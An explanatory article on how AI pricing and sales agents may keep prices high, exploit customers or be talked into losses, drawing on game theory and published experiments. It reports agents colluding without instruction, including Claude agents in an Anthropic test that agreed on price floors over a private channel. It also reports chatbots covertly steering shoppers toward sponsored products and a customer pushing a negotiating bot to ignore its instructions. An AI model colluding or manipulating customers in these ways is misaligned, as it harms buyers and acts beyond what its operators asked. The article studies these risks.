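# Collusive and exploitative pricing by AI sales and customer-service agents

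## What sales and service agents decide, and how a price can harm buyers

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write) to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as email, a payment system or a price list. Businesses now use seller agents, which sell, negotiate, set prices or handle customers for them. A buyer agent shops or negotiates for a customer. Economists and lawyers have begun to ask whether, as seller agents spread, the agents of rival shops could keep prices high together, whether an agent could charge one customer more because of something it knows about that customer, and whether it could give away the money of the business that runs it.

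Businesses used software to set prices long before language models could talk to customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites studies, some a decade old, of pricing programs used at German petrol stations and by Amazon sellers. Those programs changed the price on a sign or web page. A language-model agent can also explain the price to the customer, bargain over it and issue a refund, and a manager can instruct the agent in ordinary English.

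### From answering questions to issuing refunds

The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer and competition regulator, has published guidance for businesses called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It lists answering queries, processing refunds, recommending products and running marketing campaigns as uses for the agents. Agents can also quote prices, offer discounts and haggle. An agent's effect on prices depends mostly on which of these tasks it can do without a person.

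Some agents mostly talk to customers. CarMax, an American used-car chain, sends every inbound call to a voice agent, according to PYMNTS's *CarMax Lets AI Take the Call, Not the Sale* (2026). The agent gives opening hours, checks whether a car is still on the lot and passes other calls to staff. CarMax is teaching it to book appraisals and test drives, but its chief executive, Keith Barr, thinks AI will struggle to take over the sale itself because every used car is different and buyers want to drive it. Yamada Denki, a Japanese chain of appliance shops, also let its voice agent recommend products. About 30,000 shoppers used the agent during a two-week trial, according to OpenAI's *How avatarin built a 24/7 retail agent with GPT‑Realtime* (2026). It asks follow-up questions to find out what the customer needs.

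Quoting is an intermediate case, in which an agent can do most of the pricing while a person still makes the offer. Salesforce, a large seller of business software, offers an agent that takes a sales representative's request, applies the company's price guides and discount rules, and writes the quote. The representative then reviews the quote and sends it, according to *Salesforce Releases AI Agents for ‘Every Step’ of the Sales Cycle* (Mitchell, 2026).

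Other agents can themselves commit the firm to a price, a discount or a payment. Fortune (2024) reported that George McGowan, a London software engineer, bargained over a mattress with a negotiating chatbot called Nibble and got the price down from £940 to £870. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, reports that Amazon's call-centre service now has an agent that checks the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, produces the return address and issues the refund. It brings in a person only when the case needs human judgment or the sum exceeds a limit that the company approved in advance. Agents can also change list prices. In an example from Salesforce's *Planning Your Cyber Week Pricing Strategy?*, a piece of marketing for retailers, competitors raise the price of a games console that is running short, and the retailer directs its agent to make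 a similar change. If the retailer has set rules beforehand, the software updates the website automatically.

An agent that isn't authorized to commit a business may still do so in practice. A business can be bound by a promise its agent had no power to make if the business led customers to reasonably believe that the agent had that power (lawyers call this apparent authority). And when a person approves two hundred drafted quotes a day, the agent that drafted them may in effect be making most of the decisions.

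Surveys differ widely on how many businesses have got this far. In Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 service staff and managers in 13 countries that ran from 9 March to 4 April 2026, 66% of service organisations reported using agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. Where respondents used AI to resolve cases, it did so without human involvement 40% of the time. Salesforce sells these agents, and only a fifth of its respondents worked at firms with 300 employees or fewer. Official American figures are much lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, puts the share of firms using AI of any kind in some business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Retail was lower still, at around 14% in early May, according to Digital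 Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The two surveys need not conflict, because most firms are tiny and have no service department to automate. It would be roughly right to say that most large call centres have seller agents, but not that most corner shops do.

### Three kinds of damage

The harm economists have studied most is a price that stays high across a whole market. Every seller charges a supracompetitive price, meaning one above the competitive level, so buyers cannot avoid it by switching sellers. This harm can occur without any customer being deceived or singled out, and a buyer cannot detect it from one seller's price alone.

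In exploitative pricing, one seller uses one customer's ignorance, weakness or personal data to charge that customer more or give them worse terms. An agent that steers a confused caller to a more expensive contract exploits that caller, even if the contract has the same price for everybody. An agent that can only recommend products, and cannot set prices, can therefore still cause this harm.

Exploitation and personalised pricing overlap but are not the same, though people often confuse them. Personalised pricing means charging different prices for the same item, based on data about the individual buyer. Suppose an item costs the seller 1, and one customer is willing to pay 1.50 and another 3. If the seller must set a single price, it earns most by charging 3, and the first customer doesn't buy. If it can tell the customers apart, it charges each what they are willing to pay, and both get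 the item. Now suppose the customers are willing to pay 2 and 2.50. The best single price is 2, and both buy. Telling them apart only makes the second customer pay 0.50 more. Whether personalised pricing hurts buyers as a group therefore depends on who the buyers are, so its critics have to show more than a difference in prices.

They also have to show that the seller used personal data. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two American advocacy groups, had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) repeats the result from one Safeway in Washington, where a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending on the shopper. The highest price was 20% above the lowest. Instacart, which soon ended the tests, said it had varied the prices at random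 in a limited test and had used no personal data. If that is accurate, the prices differed between shoppers but were not personalised.

Conversations with customers could supply the missing data. PYMNTS's *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor* reports that shoppers at Yamada Denki spoke candidly to the voice agent about their budgets because they felt no sales pressure. A budget is close to the number a seller would need to charge each customer the most they will pay, though nothing suggests that the shop used this information against them.

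The remaining harm falls on the business that deploys the agent, when the agent grants a discount that loses money, refunds an order that did not qualify, or invents a policy that the business must then honour or disown. McGowan began haggling over the mattress by trying to get the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, and other customers have probably thought of this too. An agent can repeat a mistake far more often than a human clerk because it talks to every customer, which is why the Competition and Markets Authority tells firms to correct a fault especially fast when the agent deals with large numbers of people. Customers may gain from these errors for a while, or may rely on a promise that the business later refuses to keep.

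### A market with four sellers

Economists use a repeated pricing game to study how sellers who never speak to each other could keep a price high, even though each could win customers by charging a little less. Nearly all experiments on pricing agents use some version of this game.

The starting point is Bertrand competition, in which each firm chooses a price and customers then choose a firm. In the simplest version, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) sets it out, the cheapest firm gets every customer and firms that tie for cheapest share them. With identical costs, that drives the price down to cost. Real customers are less ruthless. Some prefer one shop's product, or its location, and will pay a few pence more for it. Logit demand is the usual formula for such customers. If seller *i* charges pᵢ, its share of all potential customers is

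qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [ Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

Here *a* is the quality of the product, a₀ is the value of buying nothing, and μ measures how attached customers are to particular sellers. The formula gives a weight to each seller and to buying nothing, and a seller's share of customers is its weight divided by the total. A lower price raises a seller's weight. When μ is small, even a tiny price cut raises it a great deal, and the market comes close to the ruthless version.

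Lee uses this market with four sellers, a quality of 2, a value of 0 for buying nothing, a μ of 0.25 and a cost of 1 per unit. All of these values except the number of sellers come from a two-seller game that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello built to study simpler learning programs. A seller's profit per round is its margin times its share, (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

If the four sellers meet only once, a seller that raises its price earns more on each sale but loses some customers, who either switch to rivals or buy nothing. These effects balance when the margin equals μ/(1 − q). All four sellers reach this balance at a price of 1.33, where each serves 24.6% of potential customers and earns 0.0815. This is the competitive price, or one-shot Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. It is above cost because customers' attachments give every seller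 a little power, so a margin alone is not evidence of collusion, and the relevant question is whether prices exceed 1.33.

If one owner buys all four shops and raises their prices together, customers have no rival to switch to, so the owner loses only those who decide to buy nothing. The profit-maximising margin becomes μ divided by the share of customers who buy nothing, which gives a price of 2.05. This is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Each shop earns 0.201, about two and a half times as much as before.

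The higher price harms buyers in two ways. Those who still buy pay 0.72 more, and the share who buy nothing rises from under 2% to nearly 24%. Under the standard formula for consumer surplus with logit demand, buyers lose about 0.66 per potential customer while the four sellers together gain about 0.48, a net loss of about 0.18.

Researchers need a way to say how far a market has moved from one benchmark toward the other. The collusion index is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

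Δ = (average profit − 0.0815) ÷ (0.201 − 0.0815)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. If all four sellers charge 1.60, each earns about 0.143 and the index is 0.51, although the price has moved only 37% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, because price rises near the competitive level add the most profit. The index also falls when prices rise above the monopoly level. If all four charge 3.00, most customers leave, profit drops to 0.034 and the index falls to about −0.4, which looks like fierce competition but is worse for buyers than a monopoly. Some of Lee's markets ended up this way, so readers of these experiments should look at the prices as well as the index.

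### Why a seller might not cut its price

When every seller charges 2.05, each can earn more by undercutting the others. In Lee's example, a seller that alone cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20. Under the demand formula, the most profitable price for that seller is slightly higher, at about 1.61.

| Situation | Price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| All four at the competitive price | 1.33 | 0.0815 each |
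| All four at the monopoly price | 2.05 | 0.201 each |
| One seller cuts, three stay | 1.61 against 2.05 | 0.355 for the cutter, 0.104 for each rival |

In a single round, cutting wins. But shops meet again tomorrow. Suppose every seller expects that any cut will send the other three back to 1.33 for good. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on next round's profit compared with this round's, so that δ = 1 means it cares equally about both. Holding the high price forever is worth 0.201 + 0.201δ + 0.201δ² and so on, which adds up to 0.201/(1 − δ). Cutting is worth 0.355 today and 0.0815 in every later round, or 0.355 + 0.0815δ/(1 − δ). Holding pays when

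δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201) ÷ (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

That threshold is easy to meet. For a shop that revises its prices weekly, a cut would be worthwhile only if the shop valued next week's profit at little more than half of this week's. Hardly any business is that impatient, though δ is also lower if the shop thinks the market may not last. The threat is also credible, because 1.33 is each seller's best price when the others charge 1.33, so no seller loses by carrying it out.

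Milder threats can also deter price cuts, but one round of punishment is too short. If rivals go back to 1.33 for only one round, a seller that cuts its price gains 0.154 and loses at most 0.12, so the cut is still profitable. Two rounds are enough to deter any seller whose δ is at least 0.74. Collusion is also easier to sustain with fewer sellers. With two, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, and the same calculation gives a threshold for δ near 0.39.

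The inequality shows that sellers can sustain a high price once they reach it, but not that they will reach it. Charging 1.33 in every round is just as stable, whatever δ is, and so are many prices in between. Four sellers who cannot communicate must settle on the same high price, and each must believe that the others would notice a price cut and respond to it. Experiments can test whether language models do this. In Lee's version, each model received the cost, the permitted prices and the results of the last 20 rounds. It was told to maximise long-run profit, but had no demand formula and could not send messages.

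The game also leaves out many features of real markets, such as new shops opening, fluctuating costs, and customers who haggle. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* reasonably argues that if collusion fails to appear in this simple setting, it may be even less likely where supply and demand shift. High prices in the game are a reason to study real markets, but they don't show that collusion happens there.

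### With and without an agreement

Four sellers charging 2.05 harm buyers equally whether or not they agreed on the price. Explicit collusion means that sellers communicate and agree on prices or on dividing the market. The calculation above describes tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices above the competitive level without communicating, each expecting the others to respond to a price cut. Competition law generally forbids explicit collusion but tolerates tacit collusion, because the law prohibits agreements, and a seller that only watches its rivals and prices accordingly has not made one.

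Agents don't fit neatly into this division. An agent with an email account could agree on a price with a rival's agent without either owner's involvement, while one that sees only competitors' prices could reach the same price without communicating. Researchers call both cases autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning that algorithms nobody designed or told to collude arrive at prices above the competitive level. The retailer whose agent raises its price on a scarce console after a competitor does has not colluded with anyone. But if rivals come to expect that response, raising a price first becomes less risky.

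There are four main views of these risks. Some people expect agents to keep prices high without being told to, and their main evidence is the pricing experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Others expect the worst harm to come to customers individually, from agents that learn in conversation what each person knows, fears and can afford. A third group thinks the firms that deploy agents will suffer first, as customers talk the agents into bargains and refunds that no manager would approve. Sceptics think the danger is overstated, because real markets mix different models, customers and rules, and because the four different models in Lee's market captured, on average, almost none of the gain from collusion.

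## The case that agents will keep prices high without being told to

People who hold this view think prices can stay high without anyone conspiring. When the same sellers compete day after day, high prices earn all of them more, so a program that is good at finding profit will tend to find high prices, whatever its owner intended. The law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke were making this argument in the mid-2010s, when pricing software was much cruder. Software can watch rivals around the clock and respond to a price cut within minutes, which leaves the seller that made the cut little time to win customers. In the repeated pricing game, faster responses mean shorter rounds and so a discount factor δ close to 1, at which holding a high price nearly always pays.

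This does not explain how sellers would reach a high price in the first place, and Ezrachi and Stucke had no examples of programs that had done so by themselves.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello supplied such programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, an old and simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, here the prices that both sellers charged in the last round, and each column stands for a price the program could charge next. The number in a cell estimates all the profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later rounds counting for less. After each round the program corrects the cell it has just used:

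new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, p′) ]

Here s is the situation, p the price charged, π the profit it brought in and s′ the situation that followed. The last term is the highest number in the new row, which is the program's estimate of what the future is worth from there. The learning rate α sets how far a single round moves the estimate. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the round earns 0.34, the highest number in the next row is 6.20, δ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. The value calculated from this round is 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.23, so the cell moves a tenth of the way there, to about 6.02. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest number in its current row. Sometimes it tries a random price, but less often as training goes on.

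The table's rows include the rival's last price, so the best price after a rival's cut can differ from the best price after a round without one. A policy of retaliation can therefore develop in the table, even though nobody wrote it and the procedure makes no reference to collusion.

Two such programs played the two-seller game and typically captured between 70% and 90% of the possible gain from collusion. If both sellers charged the same price, they would have to charge roughly 1.70 to 1.80 to gain that much, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. To find out what held the price up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and then both prices climbed back over several rounds, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts.

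The weakness of the result was that Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to reach such prices. At one price change a day, a million rounds would take over 2,700 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in 2022 that no firm plans on such a timescale. Competitors could also exploit the programs easily. The economist Timo Klein, who had found similar behaviour in Q-learning programs, accepted in 2020 that the long learning period was a practical obstacle, but thought that progress in AI might remove it sooner than people expected.

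### Language models told only to maximise profit

A language model needs no such training, because the text it learned from already includes a great deal about business. Fish and colleagues put language models into the same two-seller game. In the latest version of their paper, from August 2026, the main experiment uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They chose it because it was the only one of the five models they tried that reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller.

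Each run lasted 300 rounds, and a separate GPT-4 agent set the price for each seller. In every round, each agent received its seller's unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and both sellers' prices and its own seller's sales and profits from the last 100 rounds. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote down its plans and insights and received these notes in the next round. The agents could not message each other. They did not have the demand formula, and nobody told them that the rival was a computer program.

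The instructions, written in everyday language, made maximising the user's long-run profit the top priority and did not mention retaliation or price wars. Two versions differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. The first told the agent to explore many strategies while avoiding actions that undermine profitability. The second also encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

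Both prompts, run 21 times each, produced prices above the competitive level. Under the second prompt, which mentions undercutting, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The first prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the most the two sellers could have earned together. The table gives averages for the other treatments, with profit shown per seller for every 100 potential customers.

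| | Price | Profit | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, similar prompt that prefers early profit | 1.69 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that repeats the profit goal | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 | 1 |

The difference between the two prompts gave GPT-4 no new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, the agents answered yes in 20 out of 20 tries under either prompt. The wording seems to have changed what the agents emphasised. A shopkeeper could therefore change prices substantially with a phrase that looks like ordinary business advice, and would have no particular reason to suspect that effect.

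Fish and colleagues also told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, impatient sellers collude less, but the average price hardly changed. A rational seller could have responded the same way, because the instruction did not say how strong the preference should be. In the two-seller game, a seller can sustain the monopoly price as long as next round's profit is worth at least about 40% as much to it as this round's.

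In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, using the prompt that repeats the profit goal. Prices averaged 1.79, still well above the competitive level, but the model was not especially good at turning high prices into profit. Sellers earned 27.2 on average, whereas each would have earned about 32.5 if both had charged 1.79 in every round, so prices must have varied between sellers, rounds or runs.

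Prices also stayed high when demand shifted randomly and when the two products differed in quality. When one seller used the first prompt and the other the second, both still charged prices above the competitive level, but the seller whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. If the other seller's owner noticed this, they would have a reason to rewrite their prompt. The highest prices in these experiments might not last if owners adjust their prompts in response to what rivals earn.

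### Whether the agents avoided price wars

An agent could also keep its prices high because it started high and never experimented. Its prices would look much like those of an agent that avoided cuts because it expected retaliation. To distinguish the two, Fish and colleagues examined the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

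A model's written reasons may not be what produced its price, so the researchers tested whether the sentences had any effect. They rewound each run to an early round, erased the agent's notes, inserted a sentence about the danger of price wars, and let the agent set its price again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. When the researchers instead inserted sentences recommending undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentence must have mattered, not just the erasure of the notes.

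The inserted warnings about price wars raised prices by 0.058 under the prompt that mentions undercutting, but by only 0.020 under the prompt that repeats the profit goal. Both effects are small next to a monopoly margin of 0.92, and warnings about price wars made up fewer than three in every thousand sentences. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit-goal prompt already disposed the agents to avoid price wars, even when they did not write this in their notes. That seems plausible, though prices under that prompt may also have had less room to rise.

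The researchers then measured how each seller's price responded to its rival's. Under the prompt that repeats the profit goal, when one seller charged 0.10 less, the other charged about 0.01 less in the next round. Prices were also sticky, so a lasting cut would eventually lower the rival's price by about a fifth as much. Fish and colleagues call this response consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme, and it was stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices.

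This punishment is mild, however. If two perfectly patient sellers each expected the other to follow a price change only this far, both would do best charging about 1.56, well below what the agents charged. The agents may have responded more harshly to big cuts, which an average over ordinary rounds could miss. If they didn't, something besides retaliation was keeping prices up, perhaps reluctance to experiment. Fish and colleagues describe concern about price wars as only part of the explanation.

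### With a private channel and without one

Real agents often have email or some other way to reach each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with between three and eight of the company's Claude agents, depending on the experiment. Every agent faced the same wholesale price of 10 and was to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would cover which niche. By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. A sales manager who sent those messages to competitors would be proposing a cartel, and Anthropic had not asked for one. (Agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, also used messages to collude.)

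Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because sellers with the same costs and identical products also end up at the same price when they compete as hard as they can. The matching is a problem only if the shared price was well above 10, and Anthropic did not publish the price. The earlier agreement on price floors is evidence of collusion whatever the price was, because the agents' messages show what they were trying to do.

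Collusion is harder among three to eight sellers than between two. Anthropic's explanation for how agents could manage it is that those built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one programming experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate lines of work. Sellers that choose alike might arrive at the same price without negotiating. But similarity can also wreck cooperation. Anthropic tested agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does it. The agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

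### Two sellers who ask the same model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) works out mathematically when shared advice would push prices up and when it would push them down. In the paper's model, two sellers choose between a high and a low price in each round. If the high price is fairly profitable (r = 1.5 in the paper's notation), the profits are as follows.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
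|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, so sellers who decide for themselves in a single round both choose low and earn 2. Cao and Hu instead have both sellers ask the same language model what to charge and follow its advice.

The propensity θ is the probability that the language model leans toward the high price in a given round. The leaning is the same for both sellers. The output fidelity ρ is the probability that the recommendation a seller receives agrees with the leaning. It ranges from 0.5, where the recommendation is random, to 1. Randomness in the model's output lowers ρ, and so does a seller who ignores the recommendation.

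The provider periodically retrains the language model on the sellers' results. If sellers advised to charge a high price have earned more on average than those advised to charge a low one, retraining raises θ; otherwise it lowers θ. Suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.85. The two sellers then receive the same advice about three times in four. A seller advised to charge a high price usually faces a rival who got the same advice, and earns 2.62 on average, while a seller advised to charge a low price earns 2.38. Retraining therefore raises θ. If ρ is only 0.7, the sellers receive conflicting advice 42% of the time, and the one charging the high price earns less than its rival each time. Sellers advised to charge a high price now earn 2.37 on average and those advised to charge a low one earn 2.63, so retraining lowers θ.

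The switch happens at a critical fidelity

ρ_c = ½ × [ 1 + √((2 − r)/r) ]

which is 0.789 when r is 1.5. Below this threshold, the language model ends up recommending low prices wherever it began. Above it, the result depends on the starting point. With ρ at 0.85, a model that begins with θ under 0.154 drifts to low prices, and one that begins higher settles at 0.846. It stops short of 1 because, when almost everyone charges the high price, the rare seller advised to charge low does very well, and retraining picks this up. With perfect fidelity there is no conflicting advice, and θ climbs all the way to 1.

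Cao and Hu point out that businesses have good reasons to want high fidelity, since a firm that sets prices with a language model will usually turn down the randomness of its output so that it gets the same answer to the same question. They also expect real models to start with a fairly high θ, because business writing discusses at length how profitable coordinated pricing is. In support, they cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated 98% of the time when a game was presented as a real business situation and 37% when the same rules applied to an imaginary world.

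In Cao and Hu's simulations, less frequent retraining made high prices more likely because larger batches of data are less noisy. They ran 20 histories for each of several batch sizes, all starting from θ = 0.5 with ρ at 0.85. When the provider retrained after every round, chance results pushed most histories to low prices, and only 15% ended at the high-price outcome. That share rose to 70% with retraining every 4 rounds and to 100% with retraining every 64 rounds. Major providers release new models every 6 to 12 months, which amounts to very large batches in this framework.

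The feedback loop depends heavily on the retraining rule, which compares the average profit of sellers who charged high with that of sellers who charged low, and so mixes the effect of a seller's own price with the effect of its rival's. A rule that held the rival's price fixed would favour the low price every time, by 0.5. The loop also requires the provider to learn from competing sellers' prices and profits, which may not happen with business customers. Cao and Hu's examples of data sharing are mostly consumer settings and a voluntary programme for developers, and Fish and colleagues note that the provider excluded their queries from training. The loop cannot explain what Fish and colleagues observed, since nobody retrained GPT-4 during those runs. The correlation remains even without retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues,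 2025) analyses firms that predict what each customer will pay, and finds that customers do worse as the firms' predictions become more alike.

*Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026), a revision of the earlier paper, concludes from the same mathematics that anything that weakens the link between the shared leaning and the prices charged makes the market more competitive. Sellers could do this by using different providers (as sceptics think many already do), adding some randomness, or overruling the advice more often.

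### High prices without any threat

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. Calvano and his co-authors take this view, which implies that when prices are high without punishment, some seller is failing to maximise its profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when neither seller's program contains a threat and both are trying to maximise profit.

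The paper's simplest market has two sellers with no costs and a buyer who will pay up to 1 and takes the cheaper offer, so competition would drive the price nearly to 0. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which learns to earn, over a long run, about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. Many standard learning methods have this property. The second seller then assigns a probability to each price it might charge and uses those same probabilities to draw a price at random in every round. It never reacts to what the first seller does, so it cannot punish the first seller for cutting its price.

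Suppose the second seller picks its price at random, with a 0.37/p chance that the price is at least p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. If the first seller charges 0.50, it makes the sale 74% of the time and earns 0.37 on average. If it charges just under 1, it makes the sale 37% of the time and still earns about 0.37. A slight change to the second seller's odds makes the price just under 1 the most profitable, so the first seller's learning algorithm moves to it. The second seller then makes the other 63% of sales, at prices between 0.37 and 1, and also earns about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average.

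The second seller does not always charge 0.95 to take the whole market, because the first seller's learning algorithm would learn to charge slightly less. That response deters the second seller somewhat as a threat would, though no one designed it as one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue whenever the first uses any no-regret algorithm and the second does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. The proven fractions are small, but their numerical work suggests about 0.74. For a stricter class of learning algorithm, they also show that the second seller can set the odds of charging each price so that neither seller has a reason to change strategy.

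The result holds only if one seller adapts while the other mostly does not. When both sellers in this simple market use one of the common no-regret methods, prices fall to the competitive level. The model also has only two sellers, and its buyer always buys, which makes high prices more attractive than if customers could walk away.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, agrees that the outcome is not competitive but objects to calling it collusion. Hartline argues that collusion requires two parties, and that only the seller with the fixed odds is behaving non-competitively. The learning seller is finding the best price, as a good pricing program should when demand is steady. The dispute is partly about terminology, since the buyer pays 0.74 either way. But it also matters in practice, because a regulator who searched these pricing programs for rules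 that punish price cuts would find none. Hartline adds that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a seller that prices naively from one that is manipulating the market, and would have to deal with both.

This may also apply to the language-model experiments. In the markets that Fish and colleagues studied, the measured retaliation seemed too mild to explain the high prices. If one seller changes its price slowly and another adapts to it, the two could keep prices high with little punishment on either side, although the experiment was not designed to test that.

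### How often this would happen in a real market

These experiments show that supracompetitive pricing can arise without instruction. The result does not depend on one laboratory's design or one company's models. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) found that uninstructed pairs of language-model sellers held prices above the competitive level in both English and Portuguese, although the language affected the results. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* reports behaviour closer to dividing up a market. Its agents sold several goods and chose how much of each to supply, and they came to monopolise particular goods without being told to.

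It is much less clear how often this happens, and the rate varies widely even in simulations. *PROVE* (2026) lists ten models, used as their developers released them, that colluded at rates ranging from 14% to 85% of episodes in a single test environment. A shop's chance of running a colluding agent could therefore depend mainly on which model its software supplier picked.

Better models might also compete harder. The consultancy Keystone found that two agents running on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 rounds, while agents on the older GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. Keystone suggests that smarter models adjust faster. GPT-5.2 is newer than o3-mini and still priced well above the competitive level, which counts against this as a general rule. But its runs stopped after 300 rounds, and some of those prices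 might have fallen later. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one time horizon. The delay would still matter to customers, because a shop that changes its prices once a week needs nearly six years to get through 300 rounds.

None of these percentages can be applied to actual shops, because the researchers set up markets in which every seller was an agent, no new seller could enter, and, in most cases, all the agents ran on the same model. A forecast for real markets would require data on how often those conditions hold, and evidence from real markets, such as a study of German petrol stations, mostly concerns older pricing software. Language models have begun to set or suggest prices outside the laboratory. Fish and colleagues mention Delta and Virgin Atlantic, which have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods.

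Asking the firms might not help much. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers if it helped them set prices. It replied that it would not, and added that setting prices with competitors is illegal in many jurisdictions. A merchant who checked this way would have acted in good faith and could still be running an agent that keeps prices high.

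## The case that agents will exploit individual customers

An AI sales agent can harm a customer without the involvement of a rival seller. A skilled salesperson can find out what a customer needs, guess what they can afford, steer them to a more expensive product, avoid mentioning its faults, and later hold out until they give up on a complaint. Few salespeople do all of this well, and each can serve only a customer or two at a time. An AI agent could do it to every customer at once, and cheaply. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a comparison by Javo, a company that sells such agents, between its own agent and the human chat staff on 20 websites. The agent sold to 11.26% of the visitors it chatted with and the staff to 11.20%, but a conversation with the agent cost 1.8% as much.

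*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this argument. A shopping website can put its most profitable product at the top of a list, but a chatbot can also ask the shopper questions and use the answers. In the paper's example, a customer is looking for a leather bag. The chatbot suggests a slightly more expensive fabric one, asks whether the customer carries a laptop, and offers a matching sleeve. When the customer hesitates, it offers a discount for buying both.

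In one experiment, a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 talked to participants about two products, with instructions to steer them toward one without lying. About 36% of participants would have picked the other product if the assistant had steered the other way, and 39% did not notice any steering. Those who did notice were still more likely to choose the promoted product. But nobody bought anything, and people may be easy to sway when a choice costs them nothing.

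### Steering readers toward sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic choice. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

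The first experiment compared a search page that listed sponsored books first, a chatbot that showed them first but described every book neutrally, and a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose them. The second kept the persuasive chatbot and varied how open it was. One version warned readers and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored", and the other was instructed to hide what it was doing.

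| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that actually were promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

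Chatting alone made little difference. Most of the effect came from instructing the agent to persuade, and the effect was similar across all five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A shop could probably get the same effect from any leading model of that generation by changing a few lines of the agent's instructions.

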